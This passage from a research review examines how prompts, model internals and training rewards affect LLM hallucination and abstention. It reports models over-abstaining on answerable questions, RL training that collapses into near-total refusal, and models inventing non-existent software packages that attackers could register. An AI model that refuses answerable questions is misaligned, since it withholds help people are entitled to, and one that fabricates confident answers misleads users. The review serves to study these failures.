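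Adlakha and colleagues then compared the two instructions when the models were also given passages from a search system, as in a real product. They measured faithfulness by the share of words in a reply that also occurred in the passages. On the Google searches, the added sentence raised this share from 81.5% to 96.3% for GPT-3.5 and from 96.6% to 98.9% for Flan-T5. For Llama-2, the share fell from 83.3% to 76.5%, and it fell further on the other two collections. Alpaca's scores also fell, mostly by very little.

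The measure can't show that the instruction made Llama-2 invent more. When the researchers read its replies, they found that it often explained why it was not answering, in words that were not in the passages. A reply of only "I don't know" scored 100%, because the researchers treated that phrase as one of the passages. If a model with a score of 81.5% gave that reply to half the questions and answered the rest as before, its score would rise to about 91%. Some of GPT-3.5's improvement must come from this rule.

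The loss of useful answers is clearer. When the search had found the correct passage for a Google query, GPT-3.5 abstained 2.2% of the time under the original instruction and 39.0% under the new one. The share of words from the reference answers that appeared in its replies fell from 58% to 34%. These models are several generations old. GPT-4o wrongly abstained on only one of the ten answerable questions in Hintsanen's test, which suggests that later models handle such instructions better, though ten questions are too few to be sure.

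### When the source contains a false detail

An instruction to stay within the source does not help if the source itself is wrong. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 otherwise standard clinical cases with one fabricated medical detail inserted. GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the fabrication in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. Adding a single mitigation prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%.

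The prompt removed nearly nine tenths of the failures, but about one run in 13 still contained the fabrication. A hospital would have good reason to use the prompt but would still need to check the output. The result also shows that a newer model can do worse than its predecessor without a warning and still improve greatly with one.

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in their review in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. They describe a study that tested models on physician-validated simulated cases containing false information. The models often elaborated on the fabricated details, and mitigation prompts reduced this but did not eliminate it.

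This task requires recall as well as reading, because the model has to recognise from what it learned in training that the invented detail is suspect. A reply that repeats the detail is faithful to the case notes, so comparing it with the notes would not reveal the error. A warning could also make a model doubt a syndrome that is rare but real, so a complete test would include real rare syndromes as well as invented details.

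### When the model must judge its own recall

With no document in the prompt, an instruction to abstain is less reliable. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know2Guess*, tested nine open models on 1,080 questions without any search tool. Of these, 867 came from public collections and had known answers. The other 213 had no supported answer, and the researchers had constructed them in three ways:

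- They invented names or events, as in a question about who painted the mural "Northern Survey" for the Alderport civic hall in 2006.
- They combined plausible elements into a relation that nothing supports, such as an expedition that ended in an unnamed country.
- They left out necessary information, as in a question about which of two identical folders someone moved.

The standard prompt told each model to abstain only when the answer was unknown or could not be determined from the question. Llama-3-8B abstained on 40% of the questions with missing information, but on only 4% of those with invented names and none of those with unsupported combinations. A reader can tell from the question about the folders that it has no answer, but the question about the mural looks answerable, so the model has to detect that it has no record of such a mural. Five other models also abstained at least as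 often on the questions with missing information as on the rest. The remaining three, small models from the FLAN-T5 family, never abstained.

Newer models did much better on these 213 questions. Qwen3.5-9B abstained on 92% of them and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B on 94%. But on the 867 answerable questions, both still guessed when they didn't know the answer.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Abstentions as a share of questions not answered correctly |
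|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 419 | 399 | 49 | 11% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 383 | 453 | 31 | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 297 | 258 | 312 | 55% |

Qwen3.5-9B appeared careful on questions about invented things, but it gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones to questions about real things. Some of the 399 answers marked wrong may be acceptable, because the grading program only accepted wordings on a fixed list. The contrast still agrees with the experiment by Fan and colleagues, in which models guessed more often about real things than about invented ones.

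The invented questions may also be recognisable by their style. Meng and colleagues trained a simple program to separate them from the real ones using only words and short strings of characters. Given one question of each kind, it would rate the invented one as more likely to be invented about 98% of the time. A model could use the same cues to abstain without judging its own knowledge. The researchers acknowledge this and advise against reporting abstention on the invented questions alone.

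On the Artificial Analysis test, which gives every model an instruction to abstain, some leading models of late 2026 rarely guess and others usually do. The test doesn't show how much of the restraint comes from the instruction, because measuring that would take a second run without the instruction.

### Small changes in wording

Meng and colleagues also compared three prompts on three of their smaller models. The standard prompt opened by describing "a careful question-answering system". A compact one began "Answer the question or explicitly abstain", and the third used markers to set off the question and the answer format. All three offered the same choices and defined abstention in nearly the same way.

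The first figure in each table cell is the model's abstention rate on the 213 unanswerable questions, and the second is its rate on the 867 answerable ones.

| Model | Standard | Compact | With markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11% / 0.1% | 73% / 6% | 28% / 2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81% / 33% | 47% / 12% | 69% / 36% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% / 12% | 0% / 0.5% | 94% / 69% |

The compact wording made Llama-3-8B abstain far more often on unanswerable questions and both Qwen models far less often. Llama-3-8B gained 131 correct abstentions and lost 34 correct answers, which was a good trade. Someone who tuned the prompt on Llama-3-8B and then switched to Qwen2.5-1.5B would have had a model that never abstained on an unanswerable question.

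Llama-3-8B may respond differently to the two prompts because the compact prompt presents abstaining as an equal alternative in its first sentence, whereas the standard prompt restricts it with the word "only". The Qwen results don't fit this explanation, and nobody could have predicted the whole pattern by reading the prompts. All three models are small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest current models may well be less sensitive to prompt wording.

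Under the standard prompt, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, also cited a policy or safety restriction on 67% of all questions, although the prompt reserved that option for genuine restrictions. Meng and colleagues recorded these refusals separately. A test that treated every non-answer as an abstention would have counted them in the model's favor.

A fourth prompt told the models to give their best guess if uncertain, which helps show how many correct answers are lost when a model abstains. Qwen2.5-3B got 32% of the answerable questions right under this prompt and 28% under the standard prompt, where it abstained on a third of them. It would therefore probably have got most of the skipped questions wrong. Abstaining on an answerable question is over-abstention only if the model could have answered correctly, so the 33% in the table greatly overstates how often the model over-abstained.

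### Stronger warnings

If a polite request to abstain doesn't work, a user may try a sterner one. Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* with Abstain-QA, a set of 2,900 multiple-choice questions. Each question has five options, including "I Don't Know/None of the Above". In half of the questions, the researchers replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, which made the abstention option the right choice.

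The researchers tried each question with three prompts. The first offered the option without comment, the second warned of the negative consequences of a wrong answer, and the third applied more severe pressure, based on findings that models respond to emotional language.

The table shows results for the 900 questions about Carnatic music, a southern Indian classical tradition chosen because it is under-represented in training data. The first figure is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and the second is the share of answerable questions it got right.

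| Model | No warning | Warning | Severe warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.8% / 48.0% | 50.8% / 42.6% | 62.2% / 38.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.6% / 28.6% | 10.2% / 24.6% | 7.1% / 26.6% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 27.3% / 32.8% | 65.1% / 24.0% | 54.2% / 26.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.5% / 25.7% | 35.5% / 20.0% | 45.1% / 15.5% |

With a warning, every model abstained more but also gave fewer correct answers. The severe warning worked best for GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral 7B, but it worked less well than the ordinary one for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x22B. Even when it abstained most, GPT-4 Turbo picked a wrong option on more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

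The combined option makes these figures hard to interpret. A model may choose it because it knows the subject well enough to rule out the other four answers, but a model that knows nothing should choose it too, and both count as abstentions. Answering in free text is a different task, because there is no explicit option to decline unless the prompt includes one.

### Confidence ratings, reasoning and self-checks

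Madhusudhan and colleagues also had models rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and treated any answer rated 3 or lower as an abstention. Without a warning in the prompt, this raised GPT-4 Turbo's correct abstentions on the Carnatic questions only from 32.8% to 33.3%. With both the rating and the ordinary warning, GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct abstentions rose from 10.2% to 39.1%, but its correct answers fell from 24.6% to 14.0%. The researchers chose the cut-off of 3 because it gave the best results, so a new set of questions might show less benefit.

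Asking for step-by-step reasoning is a more promising method. Madhusudhan and colleagues report that both it and strict wording improved abstention. Cao and colleagues tried a step-by-step prompt on financial reports, and it helped GPT-4 but not Claude 2.1. In medicine, Baydili and colleagues note that written reasoning can also let a doctor examine the intermediate considerations behind a diagnosis, but they warn that a fluent explanation can make an unstable conclusion look well reasoned.

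Self-checking can mean asking a model to review its own answer, or asking it the same question again and comparing the replies. Good evidence supports the second method, including a trial by Kalai and colleagues that tested abstaining whenever two answers disagreed. However, this is a procedure run outside the model, not an instruction to it. It also fails when the model repeats the same mistake, as happened with Hintsanen's gate on conflicting sources.

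Users can also put worked examples in the prompt, including some where the right reply is "I don't know". Neither Adlakha and colleagues nor Madhusudhan and colleagues did this, so their results probably understate what a careful prompt could achieve, at least for models of that period.

No prompt removes hallucination completely, as the surveys say, but the experiments give little reason to dismiss prompting. Adding one instruction can eliminate most failures when the source plainly lacks the answer, and few other remedies take so little effort. Users still need to test the exact wording on their own model with both answerable and unanswerable questions, because a prompt that works well on one kind may do badly on the other.

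### The experiments compared

| Study | Models | Instruction | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hintsanen, 50 questions | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo | Abstain if the evidence is insufficient | Hallucination fell from 38%, 30% and 50% of questions to 0%, 0% and 6% | Two models left one of ten answerable questions unanswered |
| Hintsanen, 100 questions without text | The same three | The same | Abstention rose from 0% to 100%, 100% and 62% | True answers from memory also disappeared |
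| Adlakha and colleagues | Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5, Llama-2 | Say "I don't know" if the passages lack the answer | Word overlap with the passages rose for GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 and fell for Llama-2 and Alpaca | GPT-3.5 abstained on 25–41% of questions when the search had found the answer |
| Omar and colleagues | GPT-5 | One mitigation prompt | Runs that adopted a fabricated detail fell from 65% to 7.67% | Possible doubt about details that are rare but real |
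| Meng and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Compact wording in place of the standard one | Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 11% to 73% | Correct answers fell from 41% to 37% of answerable questions |
| Meng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | The same change | Abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 81% to 47% | None in accuracy: correct answers rose from 28% to 36% |
| Madhusudhan and colleagues, Carnatic music | GPT-4 Turbo | Severe warning about wrong answers | Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 33% to 62% | Correct answers fell from 48% to 38% of answerable questions |

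## Why does following instructions well not make the output true?

A model can fail to follow the instruction "Answer only if you know" for several reasons. It may have no reliable internal signal of whether it has learned the answer, or it may have a signal that has too little influence on whether it answers. Another demand in the prompt, such as a request for working code, may also outweigh the instruction. A model that passes every check in IFEval can still fail in any of these ways.

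### Does the model have a signal?

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the signal in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half of their questions had no answer. Some were about unsolved problems or future events, and others referred to a text that lacked the information needed.

The researchers examined each model just before it wrote its first token. They had identified 17 tokens, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", that typically begin an admission of not knowing, and treated every other token as the start of an answer. For a question x, the commit-abstain margin is

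Δ(x) = z_c(x) − z_a(x),

where z_c is the score of the highest-scoring answer token and z_a the score of the highest-scoring abstention token. A margin of zero or more means that the model is about to answer. The margin correctly predicted what the model did in its full reply 97.6% of the time.

In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time, averaged over all models and collections. Chance would give 50%. The lowest result was 64%, for Llama 3B on questions about a passage, and the highest was 91%, for Qwen 9B on questions that required several documents. All ten models therefore had some information, though imperfect, about whether a question was answerable.

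Kalai's birthday is a different case, because the question has an answer and the model lacks it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, but Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) did in *HACK*. They gave three base models more than 20,000 trivia questions and a similar number of Google searches, six times each. They assumed that a model had the knowledge if all six answers were correct and lacked it if none was. For fewer than 6% of the questions, only some of the answers were correct.

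They then asked the questions again with different prompts. Of the questions the models had previously answered correctly every time, they now got 4–6% of the trivia questions and 7–14% of the Google searches wrong. These errors can't come from missing knowledge, at least by the study's definition.

In a further experiment, Simhi and colleagues measured how certain models were when they made such errors, including versions trained to follow instructions. They used three measures, including the probability of the first token of the answer. Depending on the model and the measure, 9–43% of the errors came with high certainty. An instruction to answer only when sure is unlikely to prevent these errors, because the model's measured certainty was already high.

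Training to follow instructions seemed to make a model's certainty less useful for detecting hallucinations. In the base version of Mistral, about 20% of hallucinations had a certainty of at least 0.5, while in the instruction-tuned version about 20% had a certainty of at least 0.9. The models tested date from 2024 and have 7 to 27 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

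### Errors under an instruction to be accurate

Some prompts in the *HACK* study included explicit instructions to be accurate. Llama-3.1-8B had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt began "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate".

The table compares three kinds of prompt. The realistic prompts resembled ordinary requests for help. The last kind contained deliberate typos, described a student called Bob who only needed to pass a test, and said that guessing was better than not answering. The figures are shares of the Google searches that the model had answered correctly six times out of six.

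| Model | Realistic prompt | Demand for accuracy | Encouragement to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.1% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 11.9% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 9.2% | 9.7% | 12.3% |

Demanding accuracy gave only slightly better results than encouraging guesses. The results do not show that the demand caused errors. The models saw three worked examples when they answered each question six times, but only one in the later prompts, and having fewer examples may explain some of the mistakes. These were also base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions.

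To check that the two kinds of error really differed, Simhi and colleagues changed the models' internal activity directly. They calculated the average activity for correct answers, F, and for hallucinated ones, H, and moved the model's current state E towards the former:

E′ = E + α(F − H),

where α sets the strength of the push. This method adds no facts, so it should help only if the model already has the knowledge. On the trivia questions, it corrected 13–21% of the errors made despite knowledge and 5–7% of the others. The gap supports the distinction, although the method left about four fifths of the errors in the first group uncorrected.

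### From the signal to the decision

A model may still answer a question when it has some information that the question is unanswerable, and the reason is not obvious. Nguyen and colleagues tried to find the parts of the model that determine whether it answers.

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP, a small network that transforms the result. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, so the researchers could split the margin into separate contributions:

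Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x).

Here v₁ to v_K are the contributions of the K components, and κ collects the remaining terms.

To see which components mattered, the researchers gave each promising one a gate that could be set anywhere from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). They adjusted all the gates together so that the margin rose on answerable questions and fell on unanswerable ones. Then they repeated the adjustment twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate. They called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. They considered a component irrelevant if its gate opened or closed according to the pressure.

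The components that remained make up what the paper calls the commit-abstain circuit. It contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's heads and MLPs, with a median of 5.2%. Commitment-promoting components tended to come earlier, and in the first 70% of the layers they outnumbered abstention-promoting ones by about 2.5 to 1 on average. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a tendency to answer builds up early, and that the correction comes late and is often too weak to reverse it.

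They tested this by multiplying the output of the components that promote abstention by up to three. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model was about to answer with these components at normal strength and at three times that strength.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 4B: 38.0% → 14.7% | 9B: 12.7% → 6.7% |
| Phi-4 | mini: 35.1% → 14.4% | 14B: 19.5% → 10.8% |
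| Llama 3 | 3B: 33.7% → 22.8% | 8B: 22.4% → 17.9% |
| Ministral 3 | 3B: 25.2% → 18.9% | 14B: 38.0% → 24.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 4B: 43.3% → 40.9% | 12B: 27.9% → 25.6% |

On average, these false commitments fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, with large drops for Qwen and Phi and almost none for Gemma. But the same change raised false abstentions, where a model declines an answerable question, from 32.0% to 41.5%. Because half the questions were answerable and half were not, the overall share of wrong decisions hardly changed, from 30.8% to 30.6%. The models declined more often but did not get better at identifying which questions they should answer. Some warning prompts have a similar effect.

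Amplifying the abstention-promoting components to 1,000 times their normal strength did not solve the problem either. Most models returned to about their original rate of false commitments, though Gemma 12B's rate fell to 10.8%. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components by the same amount almost eliminated false abstentions. The researchers take this as evidence that the push to answer is stronger than the push to abstain.

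On their account, switching off the commitment-promoting components should make a model abstain more, but it did the opposite. It changed 31.7% of all decisions from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% the other way. This is partly because the labels depend on how a component's contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions. A component that always pushes towards answering can count as "abstention-promoting" if it pushes harder on unanswerable questions. The interventions show that these components affect the decision, but the idea that early components promote answering and late ones restrain it is probably too simple.

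### Information that the model does not use

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small separate network to read the circuit's contributions and decide whether the model should answer. It made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins. This is the paper's best evidence that the contributions contain information about answerability that the models do not fully use when deciding whether to answer.

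Most of the gain came from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Judging from the paper's figures, false commitments fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%.

Some of the "false commitments" may also be acceptable replies. In one of the paper's case studies, a passage about a Scottish election says that many of Labour's key figures did not return to parliament. The question was "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" and Ministral 3B's answer was "Labour's key figures did not return." The paper counts this as a failure to abstain, but many readers would consider it a sensible correction.

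Models sometimes say in a reply that a request may be impossible, then answer it anyway. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models on programming requests that nobody could fulfil. In 19% of the hallucinated replies, the model warned that something might not exist or might be impossible, and then wrote the code anyway. The share was 29% for the three models that hallucinated least, but only 4% for the two oldest models. Better models seem more likely to recognise the problem, though they do not always act on it. These shares are rough, because the language model that judged the replies agreed with human labels on the type of behaviour in only 67% of the cases checked.

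### Requests that nobody can fulfil

Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 such requests in six programming languages. Some asked for something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream of any size with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a software package, algorithm or setting that does not exist. The researchers also wrote 91 similar requests that a programmer could fulfil, to catch models that refused too readily.

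The models wrote code with no basis in reality for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. For the remaining 15%, they found a sound way to help, such as correcting a misspelled package name. The hallucination rate ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. Only one of the 1,547 replies to the solvable requests was a wrongful refusal.

One user with a deadline asked about the package `dotenv-vault-lite`, which does not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip for it. Sixteen of the 17 models failed on this request. The mistake can be dangerous because an attacker could register that name and publish harmful code under it.

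The wording of the request mattered more than the choice of model. Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between models explained 15%. For 33 requests, at least 16 of the 17 models wrote code around a non-existent package, while for ten requests none did. The models did this only 14% of the time when the package name was misspelled, but 94% of the time when a correctly spelled name referred to a non-existent JavaScript package. Unlike a typo, a name such as `dotenv-vault-lite` doesn't look wrong, because it resembles many real package names.

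The two percentages depend on the mix of requests and models. If every request had named an invented JavaScript package, results would have varied much less between requests. Even so, switching to the best model would still leave many of the invented packages.

Models also hallucinated more when a request was presented as work on internal documentation (64% of requests) than when it came from someone learning the language (43%). When the user claimed a deadline or an order from a manager, the rates fell between those two. Each request was presented in only one of these ways, so some of the 21-point gap could reflect harder requests. The order stayed the same after adjusting for the type of request, but the margin of error for the gap runs from 8 to 34 points.

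Following an instruction produces false output when the instruction assumes something that doesn't exist. If a user tells a model to use a nonexistent package, the model has to invent the package's functions to comply. To reply truthfully, it must disobey the literal request. A standing instruction to check that things exist would at least give the model a second instruction to weigh against the user's.

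### Numbers supplied by the user

A user can also put a false number in the prompt and ask the model to build on it. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this on three 7-billion-parameter models that accept images. The researchers asked each model how many objects of a certain kind were in a picture and kept the pictures for which it answered correctly. Then they asked it to describe a larger number of those objects, such as four waterlilies in a picture of three.

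The models repeated the user's false number in 43% to 64% of their replies, even though they could count the objects. In some cases they described in detail flowers that weren't in the picture, and one model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. They usually corrected the user when there were two to four objects, but with more than four, they accepted the false number in up to 80–90% of cases.

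The researchers linked this partly to the models' confidence. When a picture contained more objects, the models gave the correct count a lower probability and were then more likely to accept the user's figure. The relationship was moderate in two models and weak in the third.

A few attention heads carried the number from the prompt into the reply. Replacing the output of three to ten of these heads with its average value reduced repetition of the false number to 1% to 10% of replies. Correct counts rose from between 31% and 46% of replies to between 71% and 78%, and the models' ordinary counting hardly changed. The models could therefore count, but the number in the prompt had overridden that ability. Two of the models shared an underlying language model and many of the same heads, so the fault probably lies in how models handle text rather than images.

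Asking for an exact figure or a fixed format may have a similar effect, but the evidence is weaker. The DD-MM format in the birthday prompt may have discouraged abstention, but Kalai and colleagues did not repeat the question without it. Cao and colleagues asked GPT-4 for specific numbers, but the result is also hard to interpret because some of the extra figures may have been correct calculations.

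### Short answers and confident users

*Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests from the company Giskard, examines two common features of prompts, an instruction to be concise and the user's tone when repeating a false claim. An unsure user asks whether the claim could be true, while a very confident one calls it "an absolute fact" or says a very clever teacher explained it.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that asking for short answers reduced models' resistance to hallucination by up to 20 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 84% to 64%, and GPT-4o from 74% to 63%.

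The explanation in that report is that a correction often takes more words than a false answer. If a user asks the model to explain briefly why the Eiffel Tower wiped out the Parisian tiger, the model needs space to say that the animal never existed. Brevity should matter less when the honest reply is "I don't know", which is shorter than most guesses.

Many models were also less likely to correct a false claim when it was stated confidently. Giskard's *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* suggests that training on human ratings may cause this. Some models, including the largest versions from Anthropic and Meta, resisted this effect, so it is not inevitable.

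An explicit instruction to abstain can also outweigh a demand for a confident reply, as it did for GPT-4o-mini in Hintsanen's test.

### A trade-off in training

The conflict between following a request and sticking to the evidence can also arise during training. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this conflict in two models from 2023.

Researchers first trained LLaMA-7B, a base model, to answer questions and write summaries from supplied texts, then trained it further on general instructions and conversations. Its instruction-following score rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but its faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55. Faithfulness fell only slightly on short answers copied from a passage.

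In all these tasks, the prompt told the model not to include information beyond the given passages. Training on instructions therefore made the model worse at following that instruction. Longer replies might explain this, since they give a model more room to add things, but faithfulness also fell substantially in replies no longer than the reference answers.

Next, the researchers took Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B already trained on conversations, and trained it further on tasks with supplied texts. Its faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers rose from 0.43 to 0.82, but its instruction-following score fell from 0.79 to 0.49.

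Neither score measures what IFEval measures. GPT-4 scored instruction following by rating replies to open-ended requests, so those scores partly reflect how helpful and well written the replies were. A program estimated faithfulness by checking whether the source text implied each sentence of the output. The study shows a conflict between getting high ratings in open-ended conversation and keeping to a source, which is narrower than a conflict between following instructions and being accurate.

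Wu and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of the loss. They trained Vicuna-7B on a mixture of both kinds of data, had it write several replies to each prompt, and used automatic judges to choose the best. The score for choosing a reply was

score = task performance + 2 × (instruction following or faithfulness),

with the last term depending on the kind of task. They then trained the model briefly on its own best replies.

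| Vicuna-7B after training | Faithfulness, summaries and full-sentence answers | Faithfulness, short copied answers | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Tasks with supplied texts only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Mixture of both | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mixture, then 8,000 selected replies | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Mixture, then 2,000 more carefully selected replies | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

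Mixing the data alone recovered most of the lost instruction following, and training on the selected replies raised faithfulness further. The best version followed instructions almost as well as the original Vicuna-7B. These results suggest that the conflict came largely from the choice of training data. But similar judges selected the replies and scored the results, so, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the model may partly have learned to produce replies those judges score highly.

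It is unclear whether the leading models of 2026 still have this trade-off. The newer experiments by Simhi, Nguyen, Dasu and their colleagues don't answer this, because none trained the same model on both kinds of data in turn. Li and Liu's work on financial summaries shows that further training can still damage a model's restraint, but it also used a small, older model. Developers now train for many goals at once, which is closer to Wu and colleagues' remedy than to the training that caused the problem.

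### Would better instruction following be enough?

One could object that all these failures are signs of immature models, and that a model would stop guessing if it followed "answer only if you know" as reliably as it follows "use no commas". The best evidence for this view is that Gemini 4 Argon rarely guessed on the Artificial Analysis test in late 2026. Some of the test's questions demand an exact figure, so at least one model can decline to give one when it is allowed to abstain.

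In the same test, however, Claude Fable 5.1 usually guessed when it lacked the answer, even though it had the highest accuracy. A model this capable can very likely understand a simple instruction to abstain. It is more likely that its training left it less inclined to act on uncertainty, or less able to tell when it is wrong. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

Argon's low rate does not show that it judges its knowledge perfectly either. A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining many questions it could have answered, as the amplification experiment by Nguyen and colleagues showed on a small scale. To rule this out, someone would have to make Argon answer the questions it skipped and count how many it got right.

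General improvements have helped with some kinds of error more than others. Giskard (2025) found in December that newer models resisted hallucination no better than models from a year and a half earlier, though that was before Argon and Fable 5.1. Dasu and colleagues found that larger models did much better on some impossible requests than on others. The table shows their hallucination rates.

| Size of model | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible packages and features that do not exist |
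|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% |
| 14–32 billion | 49% | 71% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% |

A large model can learn from textbooks that a task is impossible, but not that nobody has published a package called `dotenv-vault-lite`. Even the largest models invented details for 85% of the non-existent JavaScript and Rust packages. MiniMax-M3 did much better than the others, but it sometimes reached its output limit while still reasoning and never gave an answer. Dasu and colleagues tested only open models, so the leading commercial ones may do better.

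A model that perfectly followed the instruction "answer only if you know" would never guess. But to follow it, the model must distinguish reliable recall from unreliable recall, and practice with word limits or bullet points does not teach that. Other training can improve this ability, as the differences between current models suggest. The user also has to give the instruction, and many prompts contain only a request for a figure, a summary or some code.

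## What reduces hallucination where a prompt does not?

Developers can reduce hallucination by training a model with rewards that favor abstaining over guessing, connecting it to a collection of documents, or running a program that tests each reply before anyone relies on it. A prompt does none of these things. Each method still misses some errors, and each takes time, requires money or loses some correct answers.

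### Rewarding "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning on factual questions commonly gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the same scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise in tests. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tried a different reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They collected up to ten web pages in advance for each training prompt. For each reply the model wrote, software picked the eight most relevant passages from those pages, and a larger model checked whether the reply contradicted them. The reward was 1 if it found no contradictions and 0 if it found any, so a reply of "I don't know" earned 1.

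Their training algorithm, GRPO, samples several replies to the same prompt and compares each reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards.

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model replies to a question eight times, giving one correct answer, six wrong ones and one "I don't know".

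| Reply | Advantage if only correct answers earn 1 | Advantage if abstaining also earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +2.65 | +1.73 |
| Wrong answer | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| "I don't know" | −0.38 | +1.73 |

Under the usual reward, training discourages the honest reply exactly as much as the false ones.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Both before and after training, they prompted it to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. The approximate figures below are calculated from the others.

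| Qwen3-8B on PopQA | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 20% | about 18% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% |
| Abstained | about 8% | 55.2% |
| Accuracy on the questions it answered | 22.3% | 40.2% |

The paper's abstract reports 44.4% fewer incorrect answers, but this is the drop in percentage points. The number of wrong answers fell by 62%.

The trained model lost few correct answers by abstaining. It got about 18% of questions right when it could abstain and 20.6% when Chen and colleagues made it guess every time, so it would have got only about one in 20 of the skipped questions right. But even when it could abstain, it gave wrong answers to more than a quarter of all questions, which was most of the questions it answered.

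In short biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed (from 8.8 to 8.6). Training with a reward for general quality, as judged by a language model, instead raised the share of false claims in long replies from 61.9% to 65.4%.

The method also misses some inventions, because the reward depends only on contradictions. If the model invents a staff number for a small company and none of the passages mentions staff, the invention earns the full reward.

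### How much abstaining should pay

If "I don't know" earns as much as a correct answer, a model gains nothing by answering unless it is certain. In the scheme of Kalai and colleagues, this amounts to a confidence target of 100%. The reward alone would favour abstaining on every question. Chen and colleagues prevented this with a penalty for departing from the original model, and stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. When the penalty was too weak, the replies became short and uninformative.

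Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an answer with a probability p of being right was worth 2p − 1 on average. If abstaining earns r, answering pays only when

p > (1 + r) / 2.

Two small models were trained on medical exam questions with four options plus "I Don't Know". The last two columns give the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

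| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Qwen, 4 billion parameters | Granite, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so when the reward for abstaining is −0.5, abstaining never scores better than guessing. Neither model abstained at that setting. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Qwen got 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong. Compared with that baseline, training with the highest reward for abstaining removed 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also nearly 20 correct ones. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

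Granite's collapse into constant abstention probably has to do with how GRPO calculates the advantage. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap between their rewards. With two abstentions among eight replies, each abstention has an advantage of 1.73 whether it earns 1 point more than a wrong answer or 0.05 more. *KARL* (2026) reports that such groups dominate what a model learns about abstaining, and that early over-abstention can become irreversible. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trained models to search for answers, a reward of 0.05 for refusing led to 99.9% refusals when reinforcement learning started from scratch.

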